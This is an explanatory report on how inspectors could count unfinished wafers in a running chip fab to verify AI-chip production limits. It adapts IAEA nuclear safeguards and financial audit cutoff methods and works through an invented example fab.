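# Counting and verifying the wafers in process inside a running chip fab

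## What inspectors would be counting, and why

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. In an advanced fab, the wafers are 300 millimetres across, and each carries from a few dozen very large chips to many hundreds of small ones. A wafer usually spends about three months in the fab and passes through its machines, which the industry calls tools, hundreds of times. A large fab may therefore hold more than a hundred thousand unfinished wafers on any given day. These are its work in progress (WIP), meaning all the wafers it has started but neither shipped nor scrapped.

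Fabs keep track of their WIP for their own purposes. Foreign inspectors would have a reason to count it as well if governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips and did not want to take each other's figures on trust. Inspectors could watch blank wafers arrive and finished wafers leave, but three months separate the two events. A wafer that has gone in and not come out may be halfway through the process, or it may be somewhere else entirely. The fab's records give a figure for what should be in the building:

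wafers present at the last count + wafers started − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped = book inventory

A physical count tests whether the wafers behind that figure exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar inspection, called physical inventory verification (PIV), to check a nuclear plant's own stocktaking of its uranium and plutonium.

### How wafers move through a fab

Fabs group wafers into lots, usually of up to 25, and track and move each lot as a unit. A lot travels in a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a sealed plastic carrier with 25 horizontal slots and a door on one side. The FOUP and the lot have separate identity numbers, and a lot may change FOUPs several times. The manufacturing execution system (MES) is the software that keeps the master record of every lot's contents, product, process step and status. It gets the FOUPs' positions from separate transport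 software.

Suppose a lot starts today. Staff load 25 blank wafers into a FOUP, each with a laser-engraved identity mark near its edge. The MES opens a record with a lot number, a product and a route, the ordered list of steps the product needs. An overhead transport vehicle, which runs on rails under the ceiling, carries the FOUP to a cleaning tool and lowers it onto a load port, the docking place on the front of the tool. The port opens the FOUP's door, and a sensor passes along the slots and registers which of them hold a wafer. This reading, the slot map, gives the number of wafers and their positions but not their identities. A robot arm then moves the wafers into the tool and returns them to the FOUP after processing.

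Next, a furnace grows a thin layer of oxide on the wafers. The furnace is busy, so a vehicle takes the FOUP to a stocker, an automated storage cabinet with a crane that places and retrieves FOUPs. Alternatively, the vehicle leaves it on an overhead buffer, an open shelf that hangs beside the rails. The FOUP may wait there for minutes or days. This kind of furnace usually processes wafers from several lots together, with dummy wafers in the leftover positions. For some hours, the lot's wafers are stacked with wafers from other lots, and their own FOUP is empty.

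Lithography comes next. One tool coats the wafers with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects the pattern of a single layer onto them. The wafers go through one after another, so at a given moment some are back in the FOUP, some have yet to leave it, and a dozen may be inside the equipment. An inspector who looked into the FOUP at that moment might find 13 wafers where the MES lists 25, even though none were missing. Etching follows, then more cleaning, then measurement, often of only two or three wafers from the lot. Inspectors cannot simply stop production to count, because some of these steps must follow one another within a queue-time limit, the longest a wafer may wait before the fab must rework or scrap it.

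The cycle repeats for dozens of layers, and a lot usually changes along the way. A wafer may break, leaving 24. Engineers may take three out for an experiment, and the MES then gives those three their own lot number. A sorter, a machine that opens FOUPs and reads the mark on each wafer, may move the rest into a clean carrier. These changes aren't suspicious, but they must appear in the records that inspectors compare with what they find. The fab also has test and dummy wafers, which it uses to check or fill tools and does not intend to turn into product. They look much like the other wafers and sit in the same kind of FOUP.

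### What AI agreement proposals ask for

The case for inspecting fabs rests largely on how few of them make advanced AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. They think only two or three plants likely run the process generation used for most AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this concentration as an asset governments should protect, because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor.

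Proposals differ on what inspections should achieve. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have inspectors determine the quantity and nature of the chips a fab produces, if necessary through a continuous presence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two example restrictions, a maximum number of chips and a rule that fabs make only authorised designs. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), fabs would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global registry, and an international body would coordinate the declarations and inspections. These are aims, and an inspector would still need a method for checking a fab's declared figure against the wafers on its floor.

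The nearest thing to a stock count is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of verification measures. Its entry on physically inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs covers checks on agreed on-chip measures, claimed manufacturing capacity, and unauthorised production or distribution. These checks would use human inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees. A note reads "Includes inventory audits", but the entry has no details on what the auditors would count, or how.

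Scher and Thiergart rate the measure's feasibility as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and put in place. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise classes physical inspection, including inspection of fabs, as currently deployable, but warns that it takes a great deal of labour. Ansari also reports that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* placed fab inspections among the methods that need some additional research. The ratings are compatible if they are about sending people into a building, but they give little indication of whether those people could account for a hundred thousand moving wafers.

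The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires broader coverage. Its Article VI would place new AI chips under monitoring from fabrication until their installation in a declared data centre. Monitoring would also cover the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. A facility that cannot be tracked would have to stop producing AI chips. The agreement's executive council could also cap total annual output to prevent any party from building up a stockpile before withdrawing. Negotiators would still have to write the annex setting out the monitoring methods. A cap would make counting more important, because a party could then break the agreement simply by making too many otherwise legal chips.

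Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals that specify concrete enforcement or verification measures. They found fab inspections in three of them: *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Scher and Thiergart's catalogue, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They found chip production tracking in six, including the 2025 draft agreement. Tracking without inspection is weak if the first entry in the chain is the fab's own report of how many wafers it processed, because a fab that underreports keeps the surplus out of the chain from the start.

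Harack and colleagues warn that human inspectors can notice sensitive things they were not sent to look at, and that detailed inspection scales badly. They are still optimistic about data centres, because a visitor would see little beyond the building's layout and hardware inventory. That reasoning applies poorly to a fab, where the choice of tools, their number and the amount of each customer's product on the floor are themselves commercial secrets.

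*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an older sketch, but it gives the fullest picture of a verification regime for fabs. It describes how states might verify accounts of AI chips using methods with precedents in nuclear arms control, and is meant as an illustration, not a policy recommendation. Fabs would report their chips and chip-making machines. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would monitor production levels, procurement records would reveal purchases of materials inconsistent with declared output, and inspectors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments. Most of this measures flows into, through and out of the plant. Baker also includes on-site inspections, but those for undeclared items inside fabs look for machines, and the sampling of identity numbers covers finished chips, so the scheme has no separate count of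 unfinished wafers.

No published proposal appears to contain a procedure for counting wafers in process, so anyone who wanted one would have to assemble it from fab practice, nuclear safeguards and auditing. Two papers address related problems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) does cover the fab, but its subject is hardware integrity, meaning whether anyone has tampered with a chip between design and manufacture.

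### Missing wafers, undeclared wafers and wafers with the wrong product

A fab might have removed wafers that its records still list. To check for this, inspectors pick entries from the records and ask to see the wafers. Baker's "diversion detection inspections" do this for finished chips, with a random sample of identity numbers that the operator must match with physical items. This check is harder with work in progress, because an honest operator may have to answer that the wafer is in a furnace until the evening.

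How much a few missing wafers matter depends on what they carry. The die (the bare chip before packaging) of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures about 800 square millimetres. Roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so a full FOUP holds about 1,500. If half of them worked, the FOUP would yield 750 processors. The 2025 draft agreement bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and its drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the agreement's ceiling for a training run, 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. At the same efficiency, 750 would reach it in a little over two weeks. A thief would still have to finish the wafers and obtain high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which is a good reason for Article VI to cover those stages too. Wafers near the end of their route are presumably more tempting to steal, since another plant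 would have less left to do.

Whether a wafer is missing also depends on where the fab's boundary is drawn. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two fabs of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC that are connected by a wafer bridge, where an automated overhead track can carry wafers between the buildings. They function as a single fab in production, but US export rules treat them as two, and only one is on the US list of restricted entities. An inventory of one building would be unreliable if a lot could cross the bridge during the count, so either the declared boundary has to include everything the transport system can reach, or inspectors have to monitor the bridge.

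The opposite violation is a wafer on the floor that the records do not list. The fab may have started it without opening an MES record, entered it as scrapped but kept processing it, or kept it among the test wafers despite its product pattern. No sample drawn from the fab's own list, however large, would include such a wafer, so inspectors have to work from the floor to the records. They choose a physical carrier, including one that should be empty, and check whether everything in it has an entry. Baker's "undeclared item inspections" take the same approach, with inspectors posted at the exits of rooms so that staff cannot move hidden items ahead of the search.

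A declared wafer that is in its proper slot but carries a different product from the one on record is harder to catch. A fab might declare one lot of wafers as smartphone processors and print AI processors on them. The wafer count and identity marks would still be correct. Counting helps only a little with this problem. If somebody has taken a product wafer and put a dummy in its slot, the slot map looks normal, but a sorter that reads the marks will expose the swap. If the fab has used masks for an undeclared product from the start, inspectors have to examine the pattern on the wafers, the masks, or the finished chips.

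Scher and colleagues consider AI chips easy to tell from other products by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, which is fair for finished chips. An unfinished wafer has no high-bandwidth memory, because that is attached to the processor only at packaging, and in the first weeks of processing much of the circuitry is also missing. A count can at least record, at a fixed moment, which product the fab says each lot contains, and later tests on the finished chips from those lots can show whether the fab's claim was true.

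### The example fab

The calculations in the following sections use an imaginary plant, the example fab. Its numbers are assumptions, rounded to keep the arithmetic simple. The fab starts 40,000 product wafers a month and each stays three months, so with steady production and no losses it holds 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 product wafers. Each carrier, or FOUP, holds 25 wafers, so these fill 4,800 FOUPs. The fab declares another 1,200 FOUPs as either empty or filled with test and dummy wafers, which brings the total to 6,000.

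| Where the product wafers are | Share | Wafers | In full FOUPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage (stockers and overhead buffers) | 70% | 84,000 | 3,360 |
| On overhead transport vehicles | 5% | 6,000 | 240 |
| At load ports or inside tools | 25% | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100% | 120,000 | 4,800 |

The last column counts every wafer in its FOUP, even while the wafer is inside a tool. The tools account for 1,200 FOUPs, and the empty, test and dummy carriers also number 1,200 by coincidence.

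Real plants can be smaller or larger than this example. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, and it calls a site a GIGAFAB only if it can process more than 100,000. Industry estimates commonly put a wafer's time in the fab at around 12 weeks, but at 14 to 20 weeks for the most advanced processes, which are the ones that matter for AI chips. At 20 weeks, the same 40,000 monthly starts would leave about 185,000 wafers in the building. FOUPs are also not always full, so a given number of wafers needs more carriers than the example assumes.

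The division between storage, vehicles and tools is the least certain of the assumptions, because fabs do not normally publish where their wafers are at a given moment. Little's law, from operations research, allows a rough check. It implies that in a fab that runs steadily, the share of wafers in a place equals the share of its stay that an average wafer spends there. In the example, an average wafer would therefore spend about 23 of its 91 days at or inside tools. Engineers often describe a fab by the ratio of a wafer's total stay to its bare processing time, which as a rule of thumb is between two and four. The example corresponds to a ratio of four or slightly more, which means long queues. At a ratio of two, half of the wafers, or 60,000, would be undergoing processing when the count began. Wafers inside running tools are the hardest to count, so the example, if anything, understates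 the inspectors' difficulty.

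## How the IAEA verifies a physical inventory

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since 1962. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their uranium, plutonium and thorium to the agency and to let its inspectors check the declarations. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accounting for the material as the fundamental safeguards measure, supported by seals and cameras. The agency compares this work to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences".

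The operator of a nuclear facility counts its own material, the government reports the result to the IAEA, and inspectors check whether the count and the reports are right. The same arrangement would suit a fab, since its staff know where everything is, but it also lets the operator decide what goes on the inventory list.

### The operator's count and the inspectors' check

A count needs a defined area, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls a material balance area. People must be able to determine the quantity of every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, the quantity inside it. A plant may contain several such areas, and a government can ask for a special one around a commercially sensitive process step.

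The operator carries out a physical inventory taking, a full stocktaking on a set date. The IAEA (1985) described the procedure in a booklet on safeguards at nuclear fuel cycle facilities, and its main steps reappear in the 2022 glossary. In one of the booklet's examples, a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium usually stops production for a few days. Staff gather the material at agreed measuring points, clean out the process lines and measure the scrap from them. They then tag everything and list each item and its location. Fuel plants of this kind shut down one to four times a year, for stocktaking or other reasons, whereas a fab tries to run without a break.

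Inspectors first check that the accounting records, which show how much material the plant has received, shipped and lost, agree with the operating records, which show what the plant did. At a reactor, for example, they can work out from a year's power output how much uranium the fuel has used up and how much plutonium has formed in it. They also compare the plant's records with the government's reports. Next, they use shipping papers and other supporting documents to update the book inventory from their previous inspection.

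The PIV takes place at the same time as the operator's count or soon after it. If the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), inspectors count the items and check their identities against the list. They then use radiation detectors on a random sample to check for dummies. The IAEA calls this an attribute test. Loose material also needs a variables test, in which inspectors weigh containers and analyse samples to measure how much uranium is present and how enriched it is. The size of the random sample depends on how small a loss the inspectors want to detect and how sure they want to be of detecting it.

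A PIV may last several days, so inspectors seal the batches they have measured and leave temporary cameras running during breaks to keep the operator from presenting the same material twice. In 1985 the IAEA allowed about 30 inspector-days for the PIV of a typical fuel plant, and five to eight for a light water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor. Most discrepancies have innocent causes, such as recording or measurement mistakes, but inspectors have to trace the cause of each one.

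### Closing the balance

The last step is to compare the book inventory with the physical inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

The table defines the symbols and gives two invented cases, a fuel plant over a year and the example fab over a month in which it starts 40,000 wafers, ships 39,500 and scraps 500.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fuel plant (tonnes of uranium) | Example fab (product wafers) |
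|---|---|---|---|
| PB | Physical inventory at the beginning of the period | 60 | 120,000 |
| X | Increases during the period | 495 | 40,000 |
| Y | Decreases during the period | 500 | 40,000 |
| PB + X − Y | Book inventory at the end | 55 | 120,000 |
| PE | Physical inventory at the end | 54.2 | 119,975 |
| MUF | Book inventory minus physical inventory | 0.8 | 25 |

The fuel plant cannot account for 0.8 tonnes of uranium. This is not alarming in itself, because scales and chemical analyses are never exact and some uranium sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects the balance at a uranium fuel plant to have a standard deviation of 0.3 percent of throughput, which is 1.5 tonnes for a throughput of 500 tonnes.

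That margin can hide a serious loss. If the uranium is enriched to 4 percent, 1.5 tonnes contain 60 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For low-enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A large plant could lose close to that much within ordinary measurement error. If someone deliberately takes material and relies on this error to hide the loss, the IAEA calls it "diversion into MUF".

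The fab cannot attribute its 25 missing wafers to weighing errors or to material stuck in pipes. Staff count the wafers, though they may miscount or misread a mark. Twenty-five wafers would fill a FOUP, so the fab has to find out whether somebody scrapped a lot without recording it, overlooked a FOUP moving between stockers, or took the wafers.

A MUF of zero is weak evidence that no wafers are missing, because the operator supplies most of the figures in the equation. An operator who has removed 25 wafers can enter them as scrapped, which raises Y, or list them as still present, which raises PE. Either entry brings MUF back to zero, and only a check on the scrap or the listed wafers would expose it. Surpluses can also cancel losses. If 25 declared wafers were missing and the staff counted 25 undeclared ones in their place, the total would be correct, and inspectors would notice only if they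 compared the marks on the wafers with the list.

### Whether a fab is an item facility

The IAEA distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities. In an item facility, all the material consists of individually identifiable units that remain intact while they are there, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The agency treats any other result as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. A bulk handling facility holds powder, liquid, gas or large numbers of small pieces without individual identities, and some MUF is normal.

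A fab resembles an item facility whose items constantly move and change. Its wafers are solid, separate objects with their own marks. They do not merge, and manufacturers normally cut them into chips only after they leave the fab. Lots do split, but the IAEA already has a procedure for this, called rebatching. When a plant divides or renames a batch, it reports a decrease in the old batch and an equal increase in the new one. A fab could do the same when engineers take three wafers out of a lot for an experiment.

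The definition also requires that items remain unaltered, and a fab alters every wafer it processes. That may not rule out treating a fab as an item facility. The IAEA calls the light water reactor a typical item facility because each fuel assembly stays in one piece, even though some of the uranium inside it splits and some turns into plutonium. A wafer also stays in one piece while the fab adds dozens of layers to it.

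The comparison between reactor fuel and wafers is weaker for verifying what an item contains. Inspectors can use the reactor's operating history to calculate how the fuel has changed, then check the result with a radiation detector. They have no equally simple instrument for identifying the product on a half-finished wafer.

The choice of item also matters. Inspectors can rely on the serial number engraved on a fuel assembly if its design makes it difficult to take apart. If staff can easily dismantle the assembly and exchange its rods, the IAEA does not consider the number reliable and requires more detailed accounts. A FOUP is like an assembly that is easy to dismantle, since tools open it hundreds of times and sorters move wafers between carriers. The item therefore has to be the wafer, because even an accurate count of FOUPs does not establish how many wafers they hold.

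The comparison is weakest on movement. A light water reactor runs for 12 to 18 months between refuellings, and the fuel in its core does not move during that time. In the example fab, 36,000 wafers are on vehicles, at load ports or inside tools at any moment. If the fab tracks test and dummy wafers only by the box, they also fit the comparison poorly, because they are closer to the IAEA's bulk category than to its items.

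The claim therefore holds only for the standard a fab should meet, which is a remainder of zero with every exception explained. For the practical work of counting, plants where inspectors can't reach some of the material when they arrive are better models.

### Material that inspectors cannot reach

The simplest case is a reactor core that stays closed. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so a calendar year may pass without the core being opened. The IAEA then carries out a "PIV equivalent". Inspectors verify the fuel outside the core as usual. For the fuel inside, they accept a list based on the last loading, provided that the core has been under seal since the previous PIV. Inspectors look at the fuel and measure it when the operator next opens the core. The method relies on the earlier inspection and on a seal that would show whether anyone had opened the reactor since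 then.

Some other reactors refuel while running. Machines push fresh fuel in and take spent fuel out, and inspectors never get access to the core. The inspectors take an initial inventory, then assume that input equals output as long as the operating data, seals and cameras show nothing unusual. A counter records the bundles entering the spent fuel store. A process tool is more like this kind of reactor than like the sealed core, because wafers continually enter and leave it.

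Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of connected centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235. Whitaker (1990), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors, explains that the operator cannot shut down or clean out this system for a stocktaking, so it empties whatever it can. The operator redirects the gas to empty collecting vessels and to feed cylinders that staff have already weighed. Staff then drain the full vessels into cylinders and weigh those too.

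The operator calculates the rest. In a plant with a capacity of one million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year, Whitaker expects about 500 kilograms of uranium to remain as gas, which the operator calculates from the system's volume, temperature and pressure. A roughly similar amount has settled as solids, which the operator estimates from expected rates of deposition and chemical reaction. The uncertainty is about 10 percent.

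A nuclear inspector can accept a 10 percent error because the quantity is so small. The 500 kilograms are less than a tenth of the uranium in one full feed cylinder of the largest type, and the plant uses around 200 of those a year. A 10 percent error would be 50 kilograms of uranium, which at an enrichment of 5 percent or less contains at most 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235, far below the 75 kilograms in a significant quantity. The same error on the 30,000 wafers at or inside the example fab's tools would be 3,000 wafers, or 120 full FOUPs. If they all carried AI chips, they would make 90,000 processors at the yield assumed earlier. A fab could copy the practice of emptying what it can, but it would need a much more accurate figure for the remainder.

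The IAEA describes a third approach, near real time accountancy, as particularly suited to bulk areas with a large throughput. The operator keeps detailed data on every item and every change, including the measurement uncertainties, and makes them available to inspectors with little delay. Inspectors can then close balances more often than once a year. If the operator cannot measure what is inside the equipment, it has to use a documented technique to estimate the contents of each piece separately, and state the uncertainty. A fab's MES already collects much of the equivalent data on wafers. The difficulty would be giving inspectors a copy that the fab could not edit.

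*The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues) describes how inspectors dealt with a similar difficulty at Georges Besse II, a very large French centrifuge plant. Scales under the cylinders provide readings every ten minutes, and other instruments provide enrichment data. Copies go to a server in the inspectors' custody. Since November 2020, the IAEA has used this system to verify material in process during the physical inventory verification (PIV), and the operator no longer has to disconnect cylinders from the process for it.

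The IAEA has cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 percent. Euratom, the European inspectorate that also covers the plant, has kept its effort unchanged, partly to maintain the system. Staff of both inspectorates helped write the paper, which covers only some months of full operation, so the result is encouraging but early. The result also depends on conditions that a fab would probably insist on. The operator limits how often it releases readings, to protect commercial information and centrifuge technology, and security systems keep malicious code from travelling back into the plant. Inspectors still visit without warning to check that the data are genuine.

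### Inspections between the annual counts

A yearly PIV might reveal a theft eleven months late, so the IAEA also verifies part or all of the stock between the operator's full counts. These checks are called interim inventory verifications. Inspectors come more often for material that somebody could turn into a weapon more quickly. For unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the 1985 booklet gives an interval of up to four weeks.

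Another reason fabs would need frequent inspections is that most wafers would enter and leave between annual counts. The example fab starts 480,000 wafers a year but holds only 120,000 at a time, so an annual count would miss three quarters of them. Staff could start an undeclared lot the day after the inspectors left and ship it nine months before they returned. To count every wafer at least once, inspectors would have to come at least every three months, which is how long a wafer spends in this fab. Alternatively, they could come at times the fab could not predict.

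The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere, although it may carry out some inspections without notice. A week is long enough for an operator to cover a shortage with material borrowed from another plant. One remedy is to inspect several plants at the same time, so that the same material cannot be counted in two inventories.

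Another method is the short-notice random inspection, which the IAEA developed for fuel fabrication plants. The operator regularly submits its operational data to a "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors choose a date at random, arrive with little warning and compare the latest entries with what is in the plant. The operator therefore has to commit to each declaration before it knows whether anyone will check it. Inspectors verify only some of the plant's transfers this way, but the IAEA regards the method as covering all of them because any transfer could be checked.

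If the example fab submitted a list of its wafers to the mailbox every hour, hiding one lot would mean leaving it off about 2,200 consecutive lists, and inspectors could arrive after any of them. Without the mailbox, the fab could wait for the inspectors' call and then add the lot to its records. The check also depends on how well the list identifies each item. Vial and colleagues point out that cylinders at enrichment plants have had no unique identification, so inspectors could confirm only that the declared number of cylinders was attached to the process. Wafers have their own marks, which would allow a stricter comparison.

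### Undeclared material in a declared plant

A PIV mainly checks for declared material that has gone missing, whereas a fab count must also find wafers the fab never declared. In 1985 the IAEA wrote that its Statute did not allow it to search for clandestine nuclear activity. It could only check that no material flowed between the plants it inspected and any the government might have concealed. In 1993, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some countries, the agency began to strengthen its means of checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Its objectives now include detecting undeclared production at declared plants and undeclared activities anywhere in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

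Undeclared production at a declared plant is the closest parallel to a secret lot in a fab. A reactor operator could put undeclared uranium into the core, leave it there until some of it had turned into plutonium, and take it out. Every declared fuel assembly would still be in place, and material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. Inspectors therefore check the reactor's seals, camera footage and operating records for an unreported shutdown, and they examine the fuel for undeclared rods.

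At enrichment plants, the operator might run undeclared uranium through the centrifuges between inspections, or enrich declared uranium further than it admits. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* lists the measures against this separately from the annual PIV and the interim verifications. They include short-notice random inspections, unannounced access to the centrifuge halls, and surface swipes, which can pick up traces of uranium with the wrong enrichment. Inspectors there also compare the pipework with drawings and photographs, because making highly enriched uranium would usually require different connections.

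Centrifuge designs are secret, so the IAEA and the countries concerned had to agree on what inspectors could do in the centrifuge halls. The IAEA considered keeping inspectors out and monitoring everything that crossed the perimeter, but judged that this would be complex, costly and intrusive. Fab owners may well prefer perimeter monitoring, also to protect their secrets, but they would face a similar trade-off. Swipe samples would probably be little use in a fab because an undeclared AI wafer leaves much the same residues as a declared one.

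Comparing flows is more promising. At Georges Besse II, the scales monitor every position where a cylinder can feed the process or collect its output. If somebody connected an undeclared feed cylinder, its weight would fall as it emptied, and the declared flows would no longer balance. Inspectors could look for a similar mismatch in a fab by comparing the number of wafers that pass through its lithography scanners with the number the declared lots require. They would have to allow for test wafers and layers that the fab prints again after a mistake, and the operator could hide a small undeclared lot among those.

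## Fixing the moment of the count and tracing what moved

An inventory list describes a single moment, the cutoff. Checking the list takes hours or days, and in a running fab most of its entries go out of date in that time.

Suppose that each lot in the example fab passes through 1,000 process steps in 90 days, and that each of the 4,800 product carriers holds one lot. A lot then moves to its next step about every two hours and ten minutes, so by the end of an eight-hour shift of checking, the average lot would be three or four steps further on than the list shows. All the lots together make 4,800 × 1,000 / 90, or about 53,000, step changes a day, which is 37 a minute. Fabs already follow this figure closely. INFICON's *Ten Metrics for Fab Health*, a page by a supplier of fab software, describes total moves per shift as the most common measure of a fab's health.

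The list also has to draw on more than one database, because the MES records each lot's contents and step while the transport software records its position. If their clocks differ by five minutes, about 185 lots will have changed step in between. The MES might show a lot waiting in a stocker after the transport software has recorded its delivery to an etching tool. These discrepancies can arise without any cheating, but an operator who had removed a lot could hope to hide its absence among them.

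This doubt is mostly about where a lot is in the building, rather than whether it is there at all. The example fab starts only about 53 lots a day and ships about as many, so in any five minutes there is roughly a one-in-six chance that a new lot has entered the inventory, and about the same chance that one has left. Inspectors who wanted only a total could ignore nearly all the step changes, but they need the lots' positions as soon as they choose an entry and ask to see the wafers.

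It would be sensible to measure the disagreement before the count. Inspectors could watch a few dozen carriers arrive at tools, note the times on their own clock, and compare them with the times in each database. They can subtract a constant difference, but if the difference varies by up to 30 seconds, about 19 lots remain in doubt, few enough to check one by one.

### Stopping the fab, pausing transport or freezing the data

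The most obvious solution is to stop everything until the count is over. Uranium fuel plants do roughly this when they shut down for stocktaking, so nobody has to reconstruct movements afterwards. This would be much harder in a fab. A furnace run lasts hours and cannot stop halfway, and lots under a queue-time limit would spoil while they waited. Staff would first have to bring those lots to safe stopping points, which might take days and would give them plenty of time to remove anything they didn't want inspectors to see.

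A milder option is to pause only transport. The vehicles finish their deliveries and then pick up nothing for, say, 15 minutes, while the tools keep processing the wafers they already have. Every carrier stays where it is, including the 240 that would normally be on vehicles, so inspectors can compare real positions with both databases. Twenty inspectors who each read one carrier number a minute could check 300 positions, or 5 percent of the fab's 6,000 carriers. They would have time to open only a few of them, so most of the count would still happen after transport resumed.

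The third option is to freeze only the data. The fab keeps running, and its software reconstructs the state of every lot at a set time, such as 06:00:00. The software should do this by replaying its event log up to that second, because lots change while an ordinary export runs. Inspectors then choose lots from the frozen list, find them wherever they are now, and use the later records to reconcile what they see with the list. The fab loses almost no production, but inspectors depend on the operator's records for everything that happened between 06:00 and the moment they see the wafers.

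If counts take place several times a year, freezing the data is probably the only one of these options a fab would accept as routine. The fab could also pause transport occasionally, since invented positions in the frozen list would be hard to defend while every carrier stood still.

### How financial auditors test a cutoff

Auditors have long accepted stock counts taken on a date other than the reporting date. *Auditing Standard ASA 501* (2023), maintained by Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, reproduces the inventory rules of the international standard ISA 501. It lets a company count its stock on another date for practical reasons if its controls over changes in the stock are effective. The auditor must then test whether the company has properly recorded the changes between the two dates. A difference between the physical count and the running records may mean that the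 controls are not working.

The American counterpart is *AS 2510*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Where a company keeps good running records and regularly compares them with physical counts, the auditor can usually observe counts either during the period or after it ends. But an auditor who is not yet satisfied about the quantities can never rely on tests of the records alone, and must also make or observe some physical counts and test the transactions in between. The rule suits a fab with a frozen list, since the MES is a running record of this kind. The PCAOB describes the requirements in AS 2510 as some of the oldest in its standards and is considering revisions.

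AccountingTools' *Inventory audit procedures* explains that auditors test cutoff by examining how the company halts deliveries and shipments for the count, and typically test the last few transactions before it. The AUASB adds that auditors may copy the movement details at the time and use them later to test how the company accounted for those movements. An older PCAOB standard on fraud suggests that auditors be on site at the end of the period to watch goods leave or staff prepare them for shipment.

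In the example fab, inspectors could check the last ten lots started before 06:00 and the first ten started after it, then do the same for shipments. The fab starts 53 lots a day, or one every 27 minutes, so each group of ten covers about four and a half hours. The list must include a lot that started at 05:50 but not one that shipped at 05:50. If the fab leaves a shipped lot on the list, that lot will seem to be missing. If it records a start time that is too late, wafers that are in the fab will seem to be undeclared.

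Auditors also test the count by tracing items from the records to the shelf and from the shelf to the records. According to the AUASB, difficulty, time and cost are not in themselves valid reasons to omit a procedure that has no alternative. An auditor who can neither attend the count nor find enough other evidence has to modify the published opinion. Fab inspectors would also need to be free to report that they could not verify part of the stock.

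The standards apply to businesses of every kind, and the AUASB's example of a hard-to-measure quantity is a pile of coal. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead readers of a company's accounts. In a fab with 120,000 product wafers, one missing lot is 0.02 percent of the stock, which few auditors would pursue. A fab can apply the logic of the cutoff test, but it has to catch smaller errors than auditors do.

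### Following one lot back to the cutoff

In an invented example of tracing, lot 7301 has 25 wafers at the cutoff. Inspectors draw it from the frozen list eight hours later, after a normal morning of production.

| Time | Event | Wafers still in lot 7301 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Cutoff: the lot is in FOUP 2218, in a stocker | 25 |
| 07:10 | Engineers split off three wafers as lot 7301-A and put them in FOUP 954 | 22 |
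| 09:40 | A wafer breaks in an etching tool | 21 |
| 11:20 | A sorter moves the lot into a clean carrier, FOUP 3046 | 21 |
| 14:00 | Inspectors draw the lot from the frozen list | 21 |

FOUP 2218 is no help by now. It may be in a washing machine, or it may hold another customer's lot. The MES directs the inspectors to FOUP 3046, where they find 21 wafers, four fewer than the list promised. To close the gap, they apply a small version of the book inventory equation:

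wafers at the cutoff = wafers found in the lot + wafers split off − wafers merged in + wafers scrapped + wafers shipped

Here, 25 = 21 + 3 − 0 + 1 + 0. The arithmetic proves little until the inspectors have seen the wafers themselves. They compare the marks on the 21 wafers and on the three in FOUP 954 with the marks on the frozen list. They also ask for the pieces of the broken wafer, since its engraved mark may have survived on one of them. If it has not, they can at least weigh the pieces to check that there is enough material for a whole 300-millimetre wafer, which weighs about 128 grams.

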